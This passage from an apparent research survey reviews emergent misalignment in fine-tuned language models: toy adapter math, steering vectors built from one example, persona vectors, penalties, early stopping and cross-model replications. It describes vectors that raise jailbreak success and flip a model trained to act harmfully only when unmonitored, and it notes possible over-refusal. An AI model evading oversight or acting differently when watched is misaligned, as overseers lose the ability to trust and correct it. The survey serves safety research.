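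A toy adapter shows one way this can happen. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 3 on every question, because all questions have something in common, and the second is 1 on medical questions and 0 on the rest. Gradient descent from zero moves the adapter's vector a in the direction of the training inputs, which are all (3, 1). At a = (0.3, 0.1), the adapter has a strength of 1 on medical questions and 0.9 on all others. The narrow solution, a = (0, 1), has a strength of 1 on medical questions and 0 on others, but its vector is about three times as long. For a given size of update, the broad solution therefore fits the training data better. The loss doesn't penalize the 0.9, because the training data contains only medical questions.

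Soligo and colleagues had to add that penalty to keep the change narrow. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which DINM also uses to limit changes outside its edit. Such a penalty can reduce accuracy on the intended task. In a related experiment, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) varied the penalty's strength while training a Qwen model on malicious answers. Raising the strength from 0.5 to 5 reduced misaligned answers from 26.3% to 3.6%, but it also lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 87.6%. A different penalty, applied only when the model moved beyond a tolerated range along one trait direction, reduced misaligned answers to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy, although results varied widely between runs.

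A simpler approach is to stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, they found a copy that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment yet. In GPT-4o, where they could not save copies, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Early stopping failed for reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared well before the models had mastered the task. Medical advice overlaps with the misalignment test's questions about safety and harm, so in that case the test partly measures the task itself.

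### A vector from a single example

Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) found a similar effect without changing any weights. They trained steering vectors by gradient descent, as Goyal and Daumé did for their supervised vectors, but on a single prompt and target answer. Cao and colleagues report that when the target was insecure code, the vectors also led the model to give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

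The effect of a vector built from one example depends heavily on the example. Dunefsky's summary of the work, *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, reports a refusal test in which the best of 24 vectors raised the attack success rate to 96.9%, but only three exceeded 70%. It also reports tests on a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when it seemed unmonitored. Adding the best vector switched 93.4% of the model's harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it switched 83.4% of its harmful choices back. The model had already learned this behavior, which helps explain how one vector could control so much of it.

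Cao and colleagues built a steering vector by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaging the resulting change in its activations over 6,000 coding prompts. They multiplied this vector by 3 and added it to the original model's activations at layers 22 to 25 of 64. On StrongREJECT, the original model gave harmful answers to none of the requests, the fine-tuned model to 19.8%, and the steered model to 23.3%. Vectors from training on secure code caused no comparable increase.

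The rate of harmful answers depends on the vector's size. In a separate sweep, the vector led to harmful answers on only 0.3% of requests at its natural size and 37.4% at 2.5 times that size. At five times, the rate was zero because just four of 313 answers were coherent. The average shift at those four layers therefore cannot explain the fine-tuned model's behavior by itself, and steering reaches similar rates only by exaggerating the shift. Both benchmarks in the study consist of harmful requests, so the result shows lost refusals and does not test whether answers to harmless questions changed, though Cao and colleagues describe it as emergent misalignment.

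They conclude that later layers are safer, since steering layers 24 and 25 had almost no effect. But those two layers belong to the group that worked best. Steering fewer layers, or leaving out layers 22 and 23, could explain the drop in effect just as well as depth.

### Persona vectors

If harmful training shifts a model along recognizable directions, a developer might monitor those directions or prevent the model from shifting along them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built persona vectors for this purpose. From a written description of a trait, their software generates prompts that bring the trait out and prompts that suppress it. The persona vector v is the difference between the model's mean activations under the two sets of prompts.

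The further training moves the average activation along v, the more strongly the model tends to show the trait afterwards. Chen and colleagues also used projections onto v to screen datasets before training.

Nadaf lists limits that the original paper reports for these predictions. When the vectors are used to monitor a model during use, much of the correlation comes from differences between types of prompt, and it is weaker among prompts of the same type. Harmful traits also tend to shift together, so a rise along one vector doesn't identify which trait caused it.

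To prevent an unwanted shift, Chen and colleagues add the vector for that shift during training and remove it afterwards. Suppose the training data reward a shift of 3 units along that vector. If the added vector already supplies the 3 units, training doesn't push the weights to learn them, and the shift disappears when the vector is removed. Subtracting 3 units during training has the opposite effect, because the weights must learn 6 units to reach the rewarded shift, and all 6 remain afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt saw a similar effect when they steered a Qwen model away from a harmful persona while training it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

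Earlier support for the method came from tests of general ability. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added tests of refusal in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained three models on data that teach hallucination or sycophancy, with and without steering by the matching vector. Without steering, training raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. The table shows percentages without steering and at the strongest steering setting.

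| Model | Trait in the training data | Attack success, no steering → steering | Trait after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 61.0 → 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72.3 → 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91.2 → 6.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 8.2 → 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20 → 14 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48 → 48 | 76.4 |

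Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. MMLU scores did not reflect this change, moving by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength varied. Some of the apparent safety gain could be excessive caution, since Tang and colleagues did not count refusals of harmless requests. Steering sycophancy gave different results on different safety tests. On Qwen2.5-14B, the attack success rate in the table did not change, but compliance with unsafe prompts from another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%.

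Nadaf tried a stricter form of prevention. The method takes a Qwen2.5-14B model that has had no harmful training and compares its activations on identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The main directions of the difference form a small subspace. Erasing it from the activations throughout training lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while erasing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior it was being trained on, so the result is less useful to a developer who wants to teach that behavior without causing misalignment.

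Applying the same projection to the weight gradients had no effect on misalignment, so constrained adapters, most of which limit changes to weights, may not prevent it either. Chen and colleagues failed in a related way when they penalized movement along a trait direction during training, because the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

### How common the effect is

Later replications confirmed emergent misalignment, but their results differ on which models show it. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. After they subtracted the misalignment that secure code caused, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, showed a significant difference both times. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models.

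Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how much its behavior worsened. They trained rank-32 adapters on eight models with 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of harmful behavior, from deception to discrimination, on prompts outside the training domain. They express each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse, much as SteeringSafety scales improvements. The average was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. It is encouraging that the last two are the newest models in the study. However, because of Qwen3.8's unusual design, the adapters reached the attention weights of only 16 of its 64 layers, so its low score may reflect resistance to this kind of adapter more than to misalignment. Ministral also lost nearly seven points of general ability, so part of its high score could reflect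 a damaged model.

Their results also suggest that the original eight questions miss some changes. Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions on average across the eight models, but the average discrimination score rose by 0.18 and deception rose in every model.

### Size, breadth and harmless training

An update with very few parameters, such as a rank-one adapter or a single vector, can change a model's answers on many subjects. A larger update can have a smaller effect. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and found that it gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time when they used low-rank adapters, but 0.3% of the time when they trained all 32 billion weights on the same data. They suggest that a harmful persona is a shortcut that lowers the loss when an update has little capacity, and that full training can learn the insecure code without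 it.

Full training is not a general remedy, though, since it gave rates of 22 to 24% on bad medical advice. The number of weights an update changes is therefore a poor predictor of how broadly it affects behavior, whether that number is small or large. The same holds for useful changes. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) recovered most of the reasoning gains of full training with rank-one adapters on every weight matrix of a Qwen2.5-32B model.

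Most of the evidence links the harm to the content of the training data rather than to training itself. Domingues and colleagues made harmless versions of 12 of their 13 datasets, with the same prompts but good answers, and training on these produced an average change close to zero. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained adapters on secure and insecure code by the same procedure. A direction from the insecure version separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% accuracy, while one from the secure version did no better than chance. These results give developers little reason to expect that training an adapter on JSON formatting or polite answers will produce a model that praises violence. However, adapters trained on harmless data have sometimes weakened refusals.

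Training on harmless data can also produce answers judged misaligned. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on scatological answers. Of the coherent answers to the eight questions, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively counted as misaligned, similar to rates reported for insecure code. Some of these may be odd answers that the judge scored harshly, and few developers would train on such data. Still, strange data can evidently shift a model's answers even when it is harmless.

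Nadaf's result is closer to ordinary practice. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B gave no misaligned answers. After training on insecure code, it gave them between 1.8% and 5.2% of the time. After training on the same code presented as educational, it gave them between 4.5% and 8.0% of the time, although this control had largely removed the effect in GPT-4o.
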